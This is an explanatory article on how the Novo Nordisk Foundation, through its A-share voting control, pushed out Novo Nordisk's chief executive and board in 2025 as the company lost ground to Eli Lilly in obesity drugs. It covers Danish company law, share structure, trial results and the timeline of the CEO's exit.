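# The Novo Nordisk Foundation's 2025 replacement of Novo Nordisk's CEO and board, and what it implies for trusts meant to restrain AI developers

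## How can a foundation with 28% of the shares decide who runs Novo Nordisk?

On 16 May Novo Nordisk (2025), the Danish maker of the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would step down. The charitable foundation that controls the company had asked for a faster succession. In October the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) disclosed that it wanted a more extensive change of the company's board than the directors had proposed, and the directors called an extraordinary general meeting (EGM) of shareholders to elect new members. At the meeting on 14 November, seven directors stepped down and the shareholders elected four new ones, including the Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who also became the company's chair.

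The Novo Nordisk Foundation (the Foundation) owns only about 28% of Novo Nordisk's share capital. Yet even if every other shareholder had voted against the new directors in November, the directors would still have won by more than three votes to one. This is partly because of the company's two classes of share and partly because of Danish company law, but the explanation starts with the Foundation itself, which is an unusual kind of owner.

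### An owner that nobody owns

Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024), a legal guide from the European association of philanthropic organisations, describes a foundation under Danish law as a self-governing legal person with its own assets, which the founder has irrevocably given up. It serves one or more stated purposes, typically for at least ten years. Its board governs it independently of the founder, and no outside person or company has any property rights in it. An enterprise foundation (also called an industrial foundation) either runs a business itself or holds a controlling stake in a company that does.

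The Foundation has no members who could vote out its board. It also has no shareholders, so a bidder could not take over Novo Nordisk by buying the Foundation.

The company's May 2025 announcement says Novo Nordisk was founded in 1923 and the Foundation in 1924, while histories of the group often start the present arrangement in 1989. These dates are consistent, because 1924 refers to the older line of foundations and 1989 to the merger that left one foundation over one company. *Novo Nordisk and Foundation Ownership*, a paper for the Business History Conference, traces the group to rival research-based companies of the 1920s, each with a foundation behind it, which came together under the Novo Nordisk Foundation in 1989. The company's articles of association still list the old rivals, Novo Terapeutisk Laboratorium and Nordisk Insulinlaboratorium, as secondary names.

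The Foundation holds its shares in Novo Nordisk through Novo Holdings, an investment company that it owns outright. Novo Holdings' fact sheet describes the company's job as managing the Foundation's assets and wealth. Novo Holdings also has a portfolio of other investments worth DKK 238 billion and is the controlling shareholder of a second listed company, Novonesis, which makes enzymes and other biological products. It took in DKK 15.4 billion from Novo Nordisk and Novonesis in 2025, according to its *Annual Results 2025*, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* ties the yearly level of the Foundation's grants to Novo Holdings' results. The Foundation decides what it wants for Novo Nordisk, and Novo Holdings, as the registered shareholder, casts the votes.

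The Foundation and Novo Holdings also share board members. The Foundation's articles require its board to try to place some of its own members on the board of Novo Holdings. Sørensen chaired both boards from 2018 until the autumn of 2025, when he gave up the chair of Novo Holdings to become chair of Novo Nordisk. Lars Green, who succeeded him at Novo Holdings, also sits on the Foundation's board.

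### How 28% of the capital becomes 77% of the votes

Novo Nordisk has A shares and B shares. The B shares trade in Copenhagen and, as depositary receipts, in New York. The A shares do not trade anywhere, and Novo Holdings owns all of them. Shares of both classes have a nominal value of DKK 0.10, but an A share carries 100 votes and a B share carries 10, according to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*.

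At the end of 2025 there were 1,074,872,000 A shares and 3,390,128,000 B shares, going by the cover page of the annual report on Form 20-F that Novo Nordisk files with the American securities regulator. Multiplying gives about 107.5 billion votes on the A shares and 33.9 billion on the B shares, or 141.4 billion in all. Novo Holdings also owned about 177.6 million B shares at the last detailed count, in November 2024. Putting these together:

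| Holder and class | Shares (millions) | Share of capital | Votes (billions) | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Holdings, A shares | 1,074.9 | 24.07% | 107.49 | 76.02% |
| Novo Holdings, B shares | 177.6 | 3.98% | 1.78 | 1.26% |
| All other shareholders, B shares | 3,212.6 | 71.95% | 32.13 | 22.72% |
| Total | 4,465.0 | 100% | 141.39 | 100% |

Novo Holdings has 28.05% of the capital and 77.28% of the votes, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. Nearly all of those votes come from its A shares, so it could sell all its B shares and still cast 76% of the votes.

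If anything, the table understates Novo Holdings' voting power. It includes the company's own treasury shares, which nobody may vote, and assumes that every other shareholder votes. Each one who doesn't slightly increases Novo Holdings' share of the votes cast.

The A shares' extra votes give Novo Holdings control but no extra money. Under the company's articles, an A share never earns a higher rate of dividend than a B share, and if the company is wound up, B shareholders get their nominal capital back first. Novo Holdings could keep its majority of the votes even if Novo Nordisk raised money by selling many new B shares to outsiders. To bring Novo Holdings down to half the votes, the company would have to issue B shares with a nominal value of about DKK 771 million, compared with its entire share capital today of DKK 446.5 million. Novo Holdings would then own only about a tenth of the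 company. The board's standing permission to issue shares, which shareholders extended in March 2026, covers only a nominal DKK 44.65 million. If the board used all of it to sell B shares to others, Novo Holdings would still have about 75% of the votes.

The 2025 announcements give slightly different figures for the same holding. In its May release, Novo Nordisk reported that the Foundation owned 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes. In its own October release, the Foundation used round lower bounds, "more than 25%" and "more than 70%". The stake did not shrink in between, since Novo Holdings reports 28.1% and 77.3% for 2025.

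### Calling a meeting and changing the board

Votes only count at a general meeting, so a shareholder who wants to change the board before the next annual general meeting (AGM) first needs an extraordinary general meeting (EGM). The rules are in the Danish Companies Act (Danish Business Authority, 2023, English translation) and the company's articles of association (Novo Nordisk, 2024, English version). That version of the articles was published after the March 2024 AGM, and shareholders have amended them since. In March 2026, for instance, they changed the region in which Novo Nordisk must hold its general meetings.

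Under article 6.5 of the 2024 version, the board, the auditor or an earlier general meeting can decide to hold an extraordinary general meeting (EGM). Shareholders with at least 5% of the share capital can also require one by writing to the board with specific proposals. The threshold is based on capital, not votes. Novo Holdings has more than five times the required amount. A few large outside investors could also reach the threshold together, but they could then lose the vote at the meeting.

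Once the board receives the request, it has two weeks to call the meeting and must give three to five weeks' notice, so the vote takes place within about seven weeks at most. If the board doesn't call the meeting in time, section 93 of the Act lets any shareholder ask the Danish Business Authority to call it. The Authority then chooses the chair, and the company pays. Novo Holdings didn't need this procedure in 2025, because Novo Nordisk's own board called the meeting on 21 October and held it 24 days later.

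Directors need only a simple majority to be elected at the general meeting. If there are more candidates than seats, section 105 of the Act gives the seats to those with the most votes. The articles reserve no seats for minority shareholders, and no outside body has a right to appoint directors. A shareholder with 77% of the votes can therefore fill every shareholder-elected seat. In most Danish companies the directors choose their own chair, but Novo Nordisk's general meeting elects the chair and vice chair directly, so Novo Holdings can decide who holds those positions too. The chair has the casting vote when the directors split evenly.

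Removing a director is no harder than electing one. Under section 121, whoever elected a director may remove that director at any time, and the section lists no grounds that shareholders must show. Shareholders often don't need this power, because the directors they elect to Novo Nordisk's board serve one-year terms. All their seats come up for election at each AGM, which must take place before the end of April. The November EGM let Novo Holdings do about four months earlier what it could have done at the AGM on 26 March 2026.

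Neither the Foundation nor Novo Holdings can appoint or dismiss Novo Nordisk's chief executive. That power belongs to the company's board, under article 11.1 of its articles and section 111 of the Act, and the chief executive runs the company day to day under the board's directions. Directors can refuse to follow the Foundation's wishes about a chief executive, but the Foundation decides whether they remain directors after the next election.

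### The seats and decisions that Novo Holdings does not control

Employees hold some of the board seats. Under section 140 of the Act, staff at a Danish company that has averaged at least 35 employees over three years can elect representatives equal to half the number of other directors, rounded up, with a minimum of two. In 2026, Novo Nordisk's board has four employee members and eight members elected by shareholders. The employee members serve four-year terms and have the same rights and duties as the other directors. Only those who elected a director can remove that director, so Novo Holdings cannot remove the employee members.

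This normally gives the shareholders' directors a two-to-one majority. After the November 2025 meeting, seven directors had left and four had joined, while Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, and the four employee members stayed on. The shareholders' side then had only a five-to-four majority until the AGM in March 2026 added more shareholder members. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, a section of its annual report, gives the count of five and the plan to enlarge it.

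For some decisions, Novo Holdings' 77% of the votes is not enough. Amending the articles of association requires two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the share capital represented at the meeting. Novo Holdings can meet the first requirement alone, but not the second if enough other shareholders attend and object, because its A shares carry no extra weight when capital is counted. Its 28.05% of the capital is two-thirds of 42.08%, so shareholders with just over 14% of the company's capital, about a fifth of what the outside shareholders own, can block an amendment by attending and voting no.

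Some changes are harder still to make. Under section 107, restricting the sale of shares, capping anyone's votes or diverting dividends to outsiders requires nine-tenths of both the votes and the capital at a meeting. A change that alters the balance between share classes also needs the consent of two-thirds of the shares at the meeting in whichever class stands to lose. Because Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, this rule prevents the outside shareholders from introducing one vote per share without its consent.

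Section 108 also sets a general limit on how a majority can use its votes, forbidding any resolution that is clearly likely to give some shareholders, or others, an undue advantage over other shareholders or the company. A shareholder who thinks a resolution is unlawful can challenge it in court, normally within three months. Electing directors whom the minority dislikes does not in itself give anyone such an advantage, and it is not among the decisions that need a special majority.

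### What the Foundation is for

If the Foundation has no owners, its own articles of association are the nearest thing it has to instructions. The Novo Nordisk Foundation adopted the current version in September 2024. It has four purposes, in this order:

1. to give a stable basis to the business and research of Novo Nordisk, of Novonesis, and of any other company in which Novo Holdings comes to have a material stake or influence;
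2. to support medical research, in particular on physiology, hormones and metabolism;
3. to support research at hospitals in Denmark that treat diabetes;
4. to support other scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

Novo Nordisk usually shortens this to a "dual objective", part commercial and part charitable. An ordinary grant-making charity has no equivalent of the commercial purpose, because it treats a company's shares only as a source of income. For the foundation, the health of the companies is an end in itself. But its articles do not define a "stable basis" or set a target for profits, share price or market position. People disagree about whether the events of 2025 fitted the phrase "stable basis".

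The Foundation's duty to keep control of the company is much more exact. It may never sell its shares in Novo Holdings, and it must prevent Novo Holdings from selling any A shares in Novo Nordisk. It must also set aside enough money to take part if the company issues new shares, so that its control is not diluted. It may buy and sell B shares more or less as it likes. According to Novo Nordisk, abolishing the difference in votes between the two classes would breach the Foundation's articles.

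The Foundation may give up control only in connection with a capital increase or, for example, a merger, and only if its board thinks this is necessary to keep the business internationally competitive. The decision needs two-thirds of the board's votes and the consent of the Danish foundation authority. Even then, the Foundation must try to keep a material influence. The clause is evidently meant for a situation in which the Foundation's control would hold the company back, and in that case it puts the business ahead of control.

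### Who chooses the Foundation's board, and who watches it

The Foundation's board elects its own members, apart from the employee representatives. Only members elected by the board may vote for new ones, and a new member needs a two-thirds majority. The articles provide for six to twelve of these elected members. At least two must have a medical or scientific background, including one with a medical background. They serve one-year terms and may be re-elected until they turn 75. Under Danish law, the board also includes representatives of the employees of the Foundation and its companies, but they take no part in nominating the other members.

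In 2026 the board had ten members. The introduction to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Board* page says seven were elected under the articles and three by employees, but the names and biographies below it show six and four. Six is the minimum number elected under the articles. If the two-thirds rule refers only to those six, four people can decide who joins them. The six are Sørensen, who chairs the board, a newspaper and museum chairman, a professor of biotechnology, a professor of cardiovascular medicine, a former technology executive, and Lars Green of Novo Holdings. All four employee members work within the group, two of them at Novo Nordisk.

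This is a very small electorate for a body that can fill the board of one of Europe's largest drugmakers. Novo Nordisk's outside shareholders, patients, the researchers who depend on the Foundation's grants, and the Danish state have no vote in it.

A public foundation authority supervises Denmark's enterprise foundations, which have their own statute, the Act on Commercial Foundations. An older page, the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Laws Governing Foundations in Denmark*, names two supervising agencies: the Civil Affairs Agency, acting for the Ministry of Justice, and the Commerce and Companies Agency, which has since become part of the Danish Business Authority. The Business Authority is very probably the relevant supervisor now. Erhvervs- og konkurrencekraftsministeren's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026), a bill amending the Act, which Denmark's business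 minister put to parliament on 25 June 2026, would remove several leftover references to the Civil Affairs Agency and transfer several of the minister's own powers to the Business Authority.

The same bill shows roughly what such a supervisor does. The authority would have to approve any change to a foundation's articles, and it could allow a change of purpose only if the old purpose had become unworkable, very hard to follow or unsuitable. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's own articles also require the board to be unanimous before applying for such a change. A foundation's auditor would have to report any non-trivial breach of the law or the articles to the authority at once. The authority could also dismiss a board member who ought to resign but will not, on grounds that include bankruptcy, long illness, conduct unworthy of the post and failure to meet the requirements in the foundation's articles.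 The loosest ground is that a member has proved unsuited to the office, and only a very bad decision about who should run a drug company would meet it.

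## How did Novo Nordisk lose its lead in obesity drugs to Eli Lilly?

The Foundation intervened in 2025 because Novo Nordisk was losing ground in a market it had opened up. According to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, Novo Nordisk launched Wegovy, the first highly effective weight-loss drug, in 2021 and went on to become Europe's most valuable company. By the third quarter of 2025, its American rival Eli Lilly was selling more of a single molecule, tirzepatide, than Novo Nordisk was of all its semaglutide products. Lilly pulled ahead partly because tirzepatide works better. The other reasons involve factories, American pharmacies and salesmanship, and it is easier to hold a board responsible for those.

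### One hormone or two

GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. It prompts the pancreas to release insulin, which lowers blood sugar, and acts on parts of the brain that regulate appetite. The natural hormone breaks down within minutes. Semaglutide is a synthetic molecule that activates the same receptors (the proteins on cells that the hormone attaches to) but lasts long enough for patients to inject it once a week. Novo Nordisk sells it as Ozempic for type 2 diabetes, as Wegovy for obesity, and as Rybelsus, a diabetes pill.

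Tirzepatide activates the receptors for two gut hormones, GLP-1 and GIP. Lilly sells it in the United States as Mounjaro for diabetes and Zepbound for obesity, while in some other countries Mounjaro covers both uses. Nobody has settled why activating the GIP receptors helps. The researchers who compared the two drugs, quoted in Applied Clinical Trials, hypothesize that it helps because GIP receptors are in partly different areas of the brain from GLP-1 receptors. They add that in preclinical models, activating both reduced weight more than activating either alone.

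In the SURMOUNT-5 trial, Aronne, Horn and colleagues randomly assigned 751 adults without diabetes to weekly injections of tirzepatide (10 or 15 mg) or semaglutide (1.7 or 2.4 mg) for 72 weeks, at the highest dose each person could tolerate (*Tirzepatide as Compared with Semaglutide for the Treatment of Obesity*, 2025). The trial ran at 32 sites in the United States and Puerto Rico from April 2023 to November 2024, according to the American College of Cardiology's *SURMOUNT-5* (2025).

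In the trial reported in Eli Lilly's *Zepbound (tirzepatide) showed superior weight loss over Wegovy (semaglutide)* (2025), people on tirzepatide lost an average of 20.2% of their body weight (22.8 kg), and people on semaglutide lost 13.7% (15.0 kg). Almost a third of the tirzepatide group lost at least a quarter of their weight, compared with about a sixth of the semaglutide group. Tirzepatide did not seem harder to take, since 6.1% of its users stopped because of side effects, compared with 8.0% of semaglutide users, though the trial was too small to compare safety properly.

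Lilly sponsored the trial, and the lead investigator, Louis Aronne, is a paid consultant to Lilly and a paid adviser to both companies. The trial was also open-label, meaning patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, so some people on semaglutide may have tried less hard or given up sooner. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 6.5 percentage points. In one of Novo Nordisk's own trials, REDEFINE 1, people on semaglutide lost 14.9% over 68 weeks by a similar measure, only slightly more than in Lilly's trial.

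The gap looks smaller in ordinary practice. *Comparative effectiveness of tirzepatide and semaglutide for obesity management*, a study of US health records, followed 2,396 patients for six months and found an average weight loss of 11.15% with tirzepatide and 8.83% with semaglutide. Six months is short for drugs that patients take for years. The study also probably understates what tirzepatide can do at full dose, because only 42% of the tirzepatide patients received one of the higher doses, compared with 68% of the semaglutide patients.

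### The shortage and the copies

Novo Nordisk's first problem was making enough Wegovy. The US shortage created an opening for compounding pharmacies, which make what Pharmaceutical Technology describes as custom-made, unbranded medicines with the same active ingredient as a marketed drug. US rules normally stop pharmacies from simply copying a marketed drug, but they are looser while that drug is in shortage. Telehealth companies such as Hims & Hers and Mochi Health, which arrange prescriptions online, began selling compounded versions of semaglutide, Wegovy's active ingredient, and gained many customers.

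The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave compounders a grace period for mass production that ended on 22 May 2025, and Novo Nordisk expected its sales to recover afterwards. In July, Novo Nordisk (2025) said its market research showed that mass compounding was continuing, with sellers passing off copies as "personalised" medicine. The company was suing over these products and had just missed its own forecasts, so it had reasons to emphasise the problem.

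Compounders copied Lilly's drug too, but in October 2024 Lilly's executives told analysts that every dose of its drugs was available and that compounded tirzepatide had not had a huge financial impact, according to ABC News' *Eli Lilly’s third quarter earnings miss and forecast cut*. Lilly's revenue that quarter was still below expectations, at $11.44 billion against the $12.09 billion analysts had forecast, and its share price dropped sharply. Most of the reversal in sales between the two companies came over the following year.

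### CagriSema falls short

By late 2024, investors were counting on CagriSema as a successor to Wegovy. CagriSema combines semaglutide with cagrilintide, which imitates amylin, another hormone that reduces appetite. The REDEFINE 1 trial compared CagriSema with each ingredient alone and with a placebo in 3,417 people with obesity or overweight. Novo Nordisk announced the results on 20 December in *CagriSema demonstrates superior weight loss in adults with obesity or overweight* (2024).

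CagriSema produced an average weight loss of 22.7%, more than either of its ingredients alone. However, Englundh (2024) reported in *Novo Nordisk Stock Plunges After Disappointing Obesity Drug Data* that the goal had been 25%, and judged the result only marginally better than Zepbound's 20.2%. Even that comparison overstates CagriSema's advantage, because the 22.7% is an estimate of the loss if everyone had kept to the treatment. The average for everyone, including those who did not, was 20.4%, which is the fairer figure to compare with Zepbound's 20.2%. The trials differed in length and in their patients, so the two drugs might rank differently in a direct comparison, but there was no sign of a clear lead over Lilly.

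The trial may have understated CagriSema's effect, because patients could change their dose and only 57.3% of the CagriSema group were on the highest dose at the end, compared with 70.2% of the group on semaglutide alone. Martin Holst Lange, the company's head of development, said it would explore whether the drug could do more. The shares still fell 19% in a day to DKK 601.30, according to The Pharma Letter's *Novo Nordisk touts CagriSema success, but results miss expectations* (2024).

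### Four changes of forecast in 2025

Novo Nordisk changed its 2025 forecast four times between May and November. Its forecasts use constant exchange rates, which leave out the effect of currency movements.

| Date | Forecast sales growth | Forecast operating profit growth | Main reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 7 May | 16–24% | 19–27% | |
| 7 May | 13–21% | 16–24% | Compounded copies in the US |
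| 29 July | 8–14% | 10–16% | Compounding, a slower market and competition |
| 10 September | 8–14% (unchanged) | 4–10% | One-off costs of cutting about 9,000 jobs |
| 5 November | 8–11% | 4–7% | Lower expected growth of its GLP-1 drugs |

A TipRanks report quotes the company's earliest forecast ranges. The company cut its forecast in May even though its results were strong. Sales had risen by 18% in the first quarter, and Fierce Pharma's *Novo's Wegovy takes a hit from compounders* put Wegovy's growth at 83%. The company blamed compounders for the weaker outlook and expected a better second half.

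In July, Novo Nordisk could no longer blame the shortfall mainly on copies of its drugs. It cited competition as a reason for lowering its expectations for Wegovy in the United States and some other countries, and for Ozempic in the US diabetes market. The shares fell another 23% that day, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Novo Nordisk blames copycat rivals for Wegovy slowdown and slashed 2025 forecast*.

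Unlike the earlier changes, the September cut to the profit forecast came entirely from a one-off restructuring cost. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that it would cut about 9,000 of its 78,400 jobs, around 5,000 of them in Denmark, to save DKK 8 billion a year by the end of 2026. The restructuring took about six percentage points off forecast profit growth for 2025. In November, the company lowered its sales growth forecast to the lower end of July's range. The midpoint of that forecast had fallen from 20% to 9.5% in six months.

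### How far behind it fell

Novo Nordisk's sales kept growing during this period. In the first nine months of 2025, Wegovy sales rose to DKK 57.2 billion from 38.3 billion a year earlier, and Ozempic sales rose to DKK 95.3 billion from 86.5 billion, according to Novo Nordisk's *Financial report for the period 1 January 2025 to 30 September 2025* (2025). But most of that growth came early in the year. At constant exchange rates, sales of its obesity drugs grew by 58% in the first half and by only 18% in the third quarter. US sales of these drugs grew by 6% in the third quarter.

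The next table compares the two companies in the third quarter. Novo Nordisk's figures are its nine-month totals minus the half-year totals in its *Financial report for the period 1 January 2025 to 30 June 2025* (2025), and its 2024 figures are partly calculated from rounded growth rates. Lilly's 2025 sales and growth rates come from American Pharmaceutical Review's *Lilly Delivers Record Q3 Results, Raises Full-Year Guidance Amid R&D Pipeline Momentum*, and its 2024 figures are calculated from those.

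| Product | Third quarter 2024 | Third quarter 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozempic (Novo Nordisk) | about DKK 29.9 billion | DKK 30.7 billion | about 3% |
| Wegovy and the older Saxenda (Novo Nordisk) | about DKK 18.9 billion | DKK 21.1 billion | about 12% |
| Mounjaro (Lilly) | about $3.1 billion | $6.52 billion | 109% |
| Zepbound (Lilly) | about $1.3 billion | $3.59 billion | 185% |

A weaker dollar lowered Novo Nordisk's reported growth in kroner, but this explains only a few percentage points of the very large gap in growth between it and Lilly. At the exchange rate Novo Nordisk used for its July forecast, Lilly's two products brought in about DKK 64 billion in the quarter, compared with about DKK 57 billion for Ozempic, Rybelsus and all of Novo Nordisk's obesity drugs.

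Novo Nordisk still led the worldwide market for branded obesity drugs by volume, with 59.2% in the year to August 2025, down from 64.6% in the year to May. This somewhat overstates its lead, because outside the United States the market data count all of Eli Lilly's tirzepatide as a diabetes drug, even when patients take it to lose weight. In the United States, Novo Nordisk's share of GLP-1 volume for diabetes and obesity combined fell from 51.1% to 47.3% between the same two periods. Those periods overlap by nine months, so the drop from summer 2024 to summer 2025 was larger than the drop in these yearly averages.

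Novo Nordisk was losing ground faster among new patients than existing ones. In the US diabetes market, it had 45.1% of monthly GLP-1 prescriptions but only 38.8% of those for patients starting on a brand. Accounting adjustments also raised its reported US sales. Drugmakers estimate the rebates they will owe on past sales, and when they lower those estimates, their reported sales rise even though patients receive no more medicine. Such adjustments, together with wholesalers building up stock, added around DKK 3 billion to US sales in the third quarter.

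The share price fell much further than the sales figures alone would suggest. The company announced Jørgensen's departure in May 2025, five days after the full SURMOUNT-5 results came out. By then the shares had lost more than half their value since mid-2024, according to analysts cited in DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Novo Nordisk CEO to Step Down*. The 23% fall in July came on top of that. When the Foundation moved against the board in October, investors had repeatedly lowered their expectations of the company's earnings over the previous year.

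### What a board could have changed

Drug factories take a long time to build and approve, so a board could have prevented the shortage only by deciding to add capacity years ahead, before anyone knew how large the demand for Wegovy would be. Novo Nordisk did spend heavily later. Its capital expenditure was DKK 41.7 billion in the first nine months of 2025, a third more than a year earlier, and it had acquired three plants from the contract manufacturer Catalent. By then, compounding pharmacies had built up their own customers.

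The company had more immediate control over how it sold Wegovy in the United States. Many Americans with obesity have no insurance cover for these drugs and pay for them themselves. Novo Nordisk was late to sell to these patients directly. It opened its direct-to-patient service, NovoCare Pharmacy, in March 2025, when Wegovy had been on the market for almost four years. In July the service accounted for about 11,000 Wegovy prescriptions a week, and people paying cash at ordinary pharmacies accounted for another 20,000. By October those numbers fell to about 10,000 and 16,000, out of roughly 270,000 weekly Wegovy prescriptions.

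Novo Nordisk did better with insurers. From 1 July 2025, CVS, a large American pharmacy and drug-benefits company, included Wegovy as the only GLP-1 drug for obesity on its standard coverage list. But coverage did not guarantee prescriptions, and that same month Novo Nordisk lowered its expectations for insured patients because of competition and slow market growth.

No board could have made semaglutide as effective as tirzepatide, but directors have some influence over later drugs through research budgets and the purchase of promising drugs from other companies. Andersen (2025), an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, wrote in *Novo Nordisk* that the company had less of a record of acquiring drug candidates, although she was encouraged by its recent interest in new pills. Any trial carries the risk of a weak result like CagriSema's, but Novo Nordisk's heavy dependence on that drug was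 partly a choice.

The FDA controlled the rules on compounding and their enforcement. But the rules allowed copies on this scale only during a shortage, so this cause is less separate from the others than it looks. Compounding also explains Novo Nordisk's missed forecasts better than it explains Lilly's rise. Both companies faced compounders under the same rules, yet Lilly's sales of tirzepatide more than doubled in a year. Compounding could explain the difference only if patients bought far more copied semaglutide than copied tirzepatide. Lilly's remark about the small effect on its business is consistent with that but doesn't prove it.

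In October 2025 the Foundation's Sørensen said that the board had been "too slow in recognizing" changes in the obesity market, and that Wegovy's growth had suffered, leading to the September job cuts, BioPharma Dive reported. He called it "a huge failure" and told both management and the board to ask what they could have done differently. Reuters reported that he also criticised the directors for not acting quickly enough to stop the decline in the United States.

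This places the blame on things a board can influence, above all the response to a market where patients shop around and pay for themselves. NovoCare's late start supports the charge, as does the September announcement in which the company called the obesity market "more competitive and consumer-driven" and promised faster decisions. It is much harder to say how much a quicker board would have helped, because an American who could get either drug in 2025 had a good medical reason to choose Zepbound, however well Novo Nordisk sold Wegovy.

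## How did the Foundation bring about the change of chief executive?

On Friday 16 May 2025, nine days after cutting its forecast for the year, Novo Nordisk announced that Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen would step down after eight years as chief executive. The Foundation published its own statement the same day. Only the company's directors could dismiss him, so the Foundation had asked them for a change of chief executive, and they had agreed after a few weeks of talks.

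### Two statements on one day

Novo Nordisk described the departure as a "mutual agreement" between Jørgensen and the board. It also disclosed that the Foundation's board had "initiated a dialogue" about a faster succession and had asked for more representation on the company's board. The company attributed the decision to recent market challenges, the fall in its share price since mid-2024 and the Foundation's wish, so it did not present the decision as entirely the board's own.

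The Foundation described the same events a little differently in *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. It confirmed that it had started the talks, but the only reasons it gave for the decision were the market and the share price, and it added that it agreed with the board's conclusion. This makes the Foundation sound as if it was supporting someone else's decision. But its chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also said the time was right for "a new profile as CEO", meaning a different kind of chief executive, though he did not explain what kind. That goes further than the company's version, in which the Foundation had only raised the timing of the succession.

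About an hour after the announcement, Helge Lund, the chair of Novo Nordisk's board, told analysts that the board had been working to a succession timetable that "did not call for an imminent change", according to a transcript from the Danish business newsletter Økonomisk Ugebrev. His statement is the best evidence that the Foundation's request made a difference, because he led the board and had no obvious reason to play down his own part. Lund also said the board took full ownership of the decision and had considered the interests of all shareholders.

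Lund repeatedly told the analysts that the company's strategy had not changed, and several of them found this hard to reconcile with removing the chief executive. Carsten Lønborg Madsen of Danske Bank said that a chief executive cannot really control the share price, and that Novo Nordisk was usually patient once it had the right strategy. Seamus Fernandez of Guggenheim Securities said that a candidate for the job would be nervous about losing it quickly if the shares fell another 30%. Simon Baker of Redburn Atlantic asked whether the board expected a new strategy or only a change in how the company carried out the existing one. Lund replied that he foresaw no significant change of strategy and that the current plan would stay the same, though a new chief executive would adapt the strategy over time.

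Poor execution would explain why the board replaced the chief executive but kept the strategy. *Novo Nordisk's former chief makes comeback to steer choice of new CEO* (Gronholt-Pedersen and Fick, 2025) quoted an unnamed source close to the company who said the Foundation was frustrated with how management had carried out the shift from diabetes to obesity. The company had devised that strategy while Sørensen was chief executive, so he had little reason to object to it. But this explanation rests on that one source.

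### Jørgensen's account, and whether the Foundation forced him out

Jørgensen gave his own account that day to Kresge (2025), in *Ozempic CEO's exit from Novo started with Teams call surprise*. He said he had joined a video call with Lund expecting an ordinary catch-up, and Lund in effect told him he needed to go. Over a little more than a day of further meetings, he came to understand that the board wanted a new leader. He said he respected the decision and that it was not for him to judge the criteria. He also said he had no unsettled issues with the board and had always felt strong support from it.

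Jørgensen told the Danish broadcaster TV2 that he had not seen the decision coming, according to Deccan Herald's *Novo Nordisk ousts CEO after falling behind in weight loss market*. Lund told Reuters that discussions about replacing Jørgensen had gone on for a few weeks, so they were well under way before Jørgensen knew about them. Jørgensen has been discreet about the Foundation since. In a later interview with Aarhus University's *Leadership*, he discussed his last day at the company and his approach to management, but not the Foundation's part in his departure.

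His exit terms also look more like a dismissal than a resignation. Under the pay policy in Novo Nordisk's *Remuneration Report 2025*, the company must give an executive 12 months' notice, while an executive who resigns gives six. Jørgensen received 12, plus severance of 24 months' base salary and pension contributions, the most the policy allows. The package came to DKK 101.4 million: DKK 42.9 million in severance, DKK 36.5 million for the notice period and DKK 22.0 million for agreeing not to work for competitors for ten months. These terms do not prove that the board dismissed him, since the two sides could have agreed on the same terms for a negotiated exit.

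Reporters mostly ignored the phrase "mutual agreement". Both Fortune (2025) and Deccan Herald wrote that the company had "ousted" Jørgensen, and "forced out" comes from the headline of Scrip's *Novo Nordisk's CEO Forced Out After Falling Behind In GLP-1 Battle*. The evidence for these descriptions varies in strength:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The Foundation asked for a faster succession | Both statements of 16 May |
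| The board had not planned an imminent change | Lund, on the investor call |
| Lund in effect told Jørgensen to go | Jørgensen's account to Kresge |
| The company "ousted" Jørgensen, or someone "forced" him out | Wording chosen by reporters at Fortune, Deccan Herald and Scrip |
| The Foundation was frustrated with how management carried out the strategy | One unnamed source, quoted by Gronholt-Pedersen and Fick |
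| The directors gave in because the Foundation could replace them | Inference from its 77% of the votes |

Jørgensen can fairly be described as "forced out", though the Foundation did not dismiss him itself. He did not choose to leave, and the board would probably not have replaced him that summer without the Foundation's request. "Mutual agreement" may still accurately describe the terms of his departure.

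It is less clear that the Foundation forced the directors. Neither statement mentions a threat to replace them, although they all knew that Novo Holdings could vote them out at the next AGM. They may also have found the request reasonable, since the share price had halved in a year and the company had just cut its forecast. They were able to refuse the Foundation, as they did in October over its plans for the board. But BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk chair, board members to quit after dispute with top shareholder* (2025) reports that the Foundation also criticised them in October for being too cautious about changing management, which suggests that they had needed some persuading in May.

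### A board seat without a vote

The Foundation also asked for more representation on the board. The next AGM was ten months away, but the board could invite an observer at once. Sørensen started attending board meetings as an observer on 16 May. The board intended to nominate him as a full member at the 2026 AGM, and the Foundation expected him to serve for two to three years.

A company spokesperson told Gronholt-Pedersen and Fick that Sørensen would take part in board meetings but have no vote. He could therefore try to persuade the directors, but he had no formal say in choosing the next chief executive.

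Although the Foundation held 77% of the shareholder votes, it wanted Sørensen to have a non-voting seat on the board. Its stated aim was to be "closer to the discussions". It already had people on the board, including Kasim Kutay of Novo Holdings, who was a full director. A vote would not have given Sørensen much influence, because he would have been one of 13 members.

Sørensen also had more authority than Kutay. As chief executive of Novo Holdings, Kutay answered to its board, and Sørensen chaired both that board and the Foundation's. From 16 May, the directors were discussing the succession in front of the chair of the body that would decide whether they kept their seats, which could influence them even if he said very little. Lund was right about the formal rules when he assured analysts that the company's governance would not change and that the chief executive would remain accountable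 to the whole board.

Sørensen had himself run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016, and Harvard Business Review twice named him the world's best chief executive. When he stepped down, the company cited growing competition in the United States and pressure on insulin prices. Jørgensen succeeded him in January 2017, and Sørensen became chair of the Foundation and Novo Holdings the following year. He chaired another drugmaker, Ferring Pharmaceuticals, from 2021 to 2023 and then became its vice-chair. He also owned 571,746 Novo Nordisk shares, worth DKK 186 million at the end of 2025.

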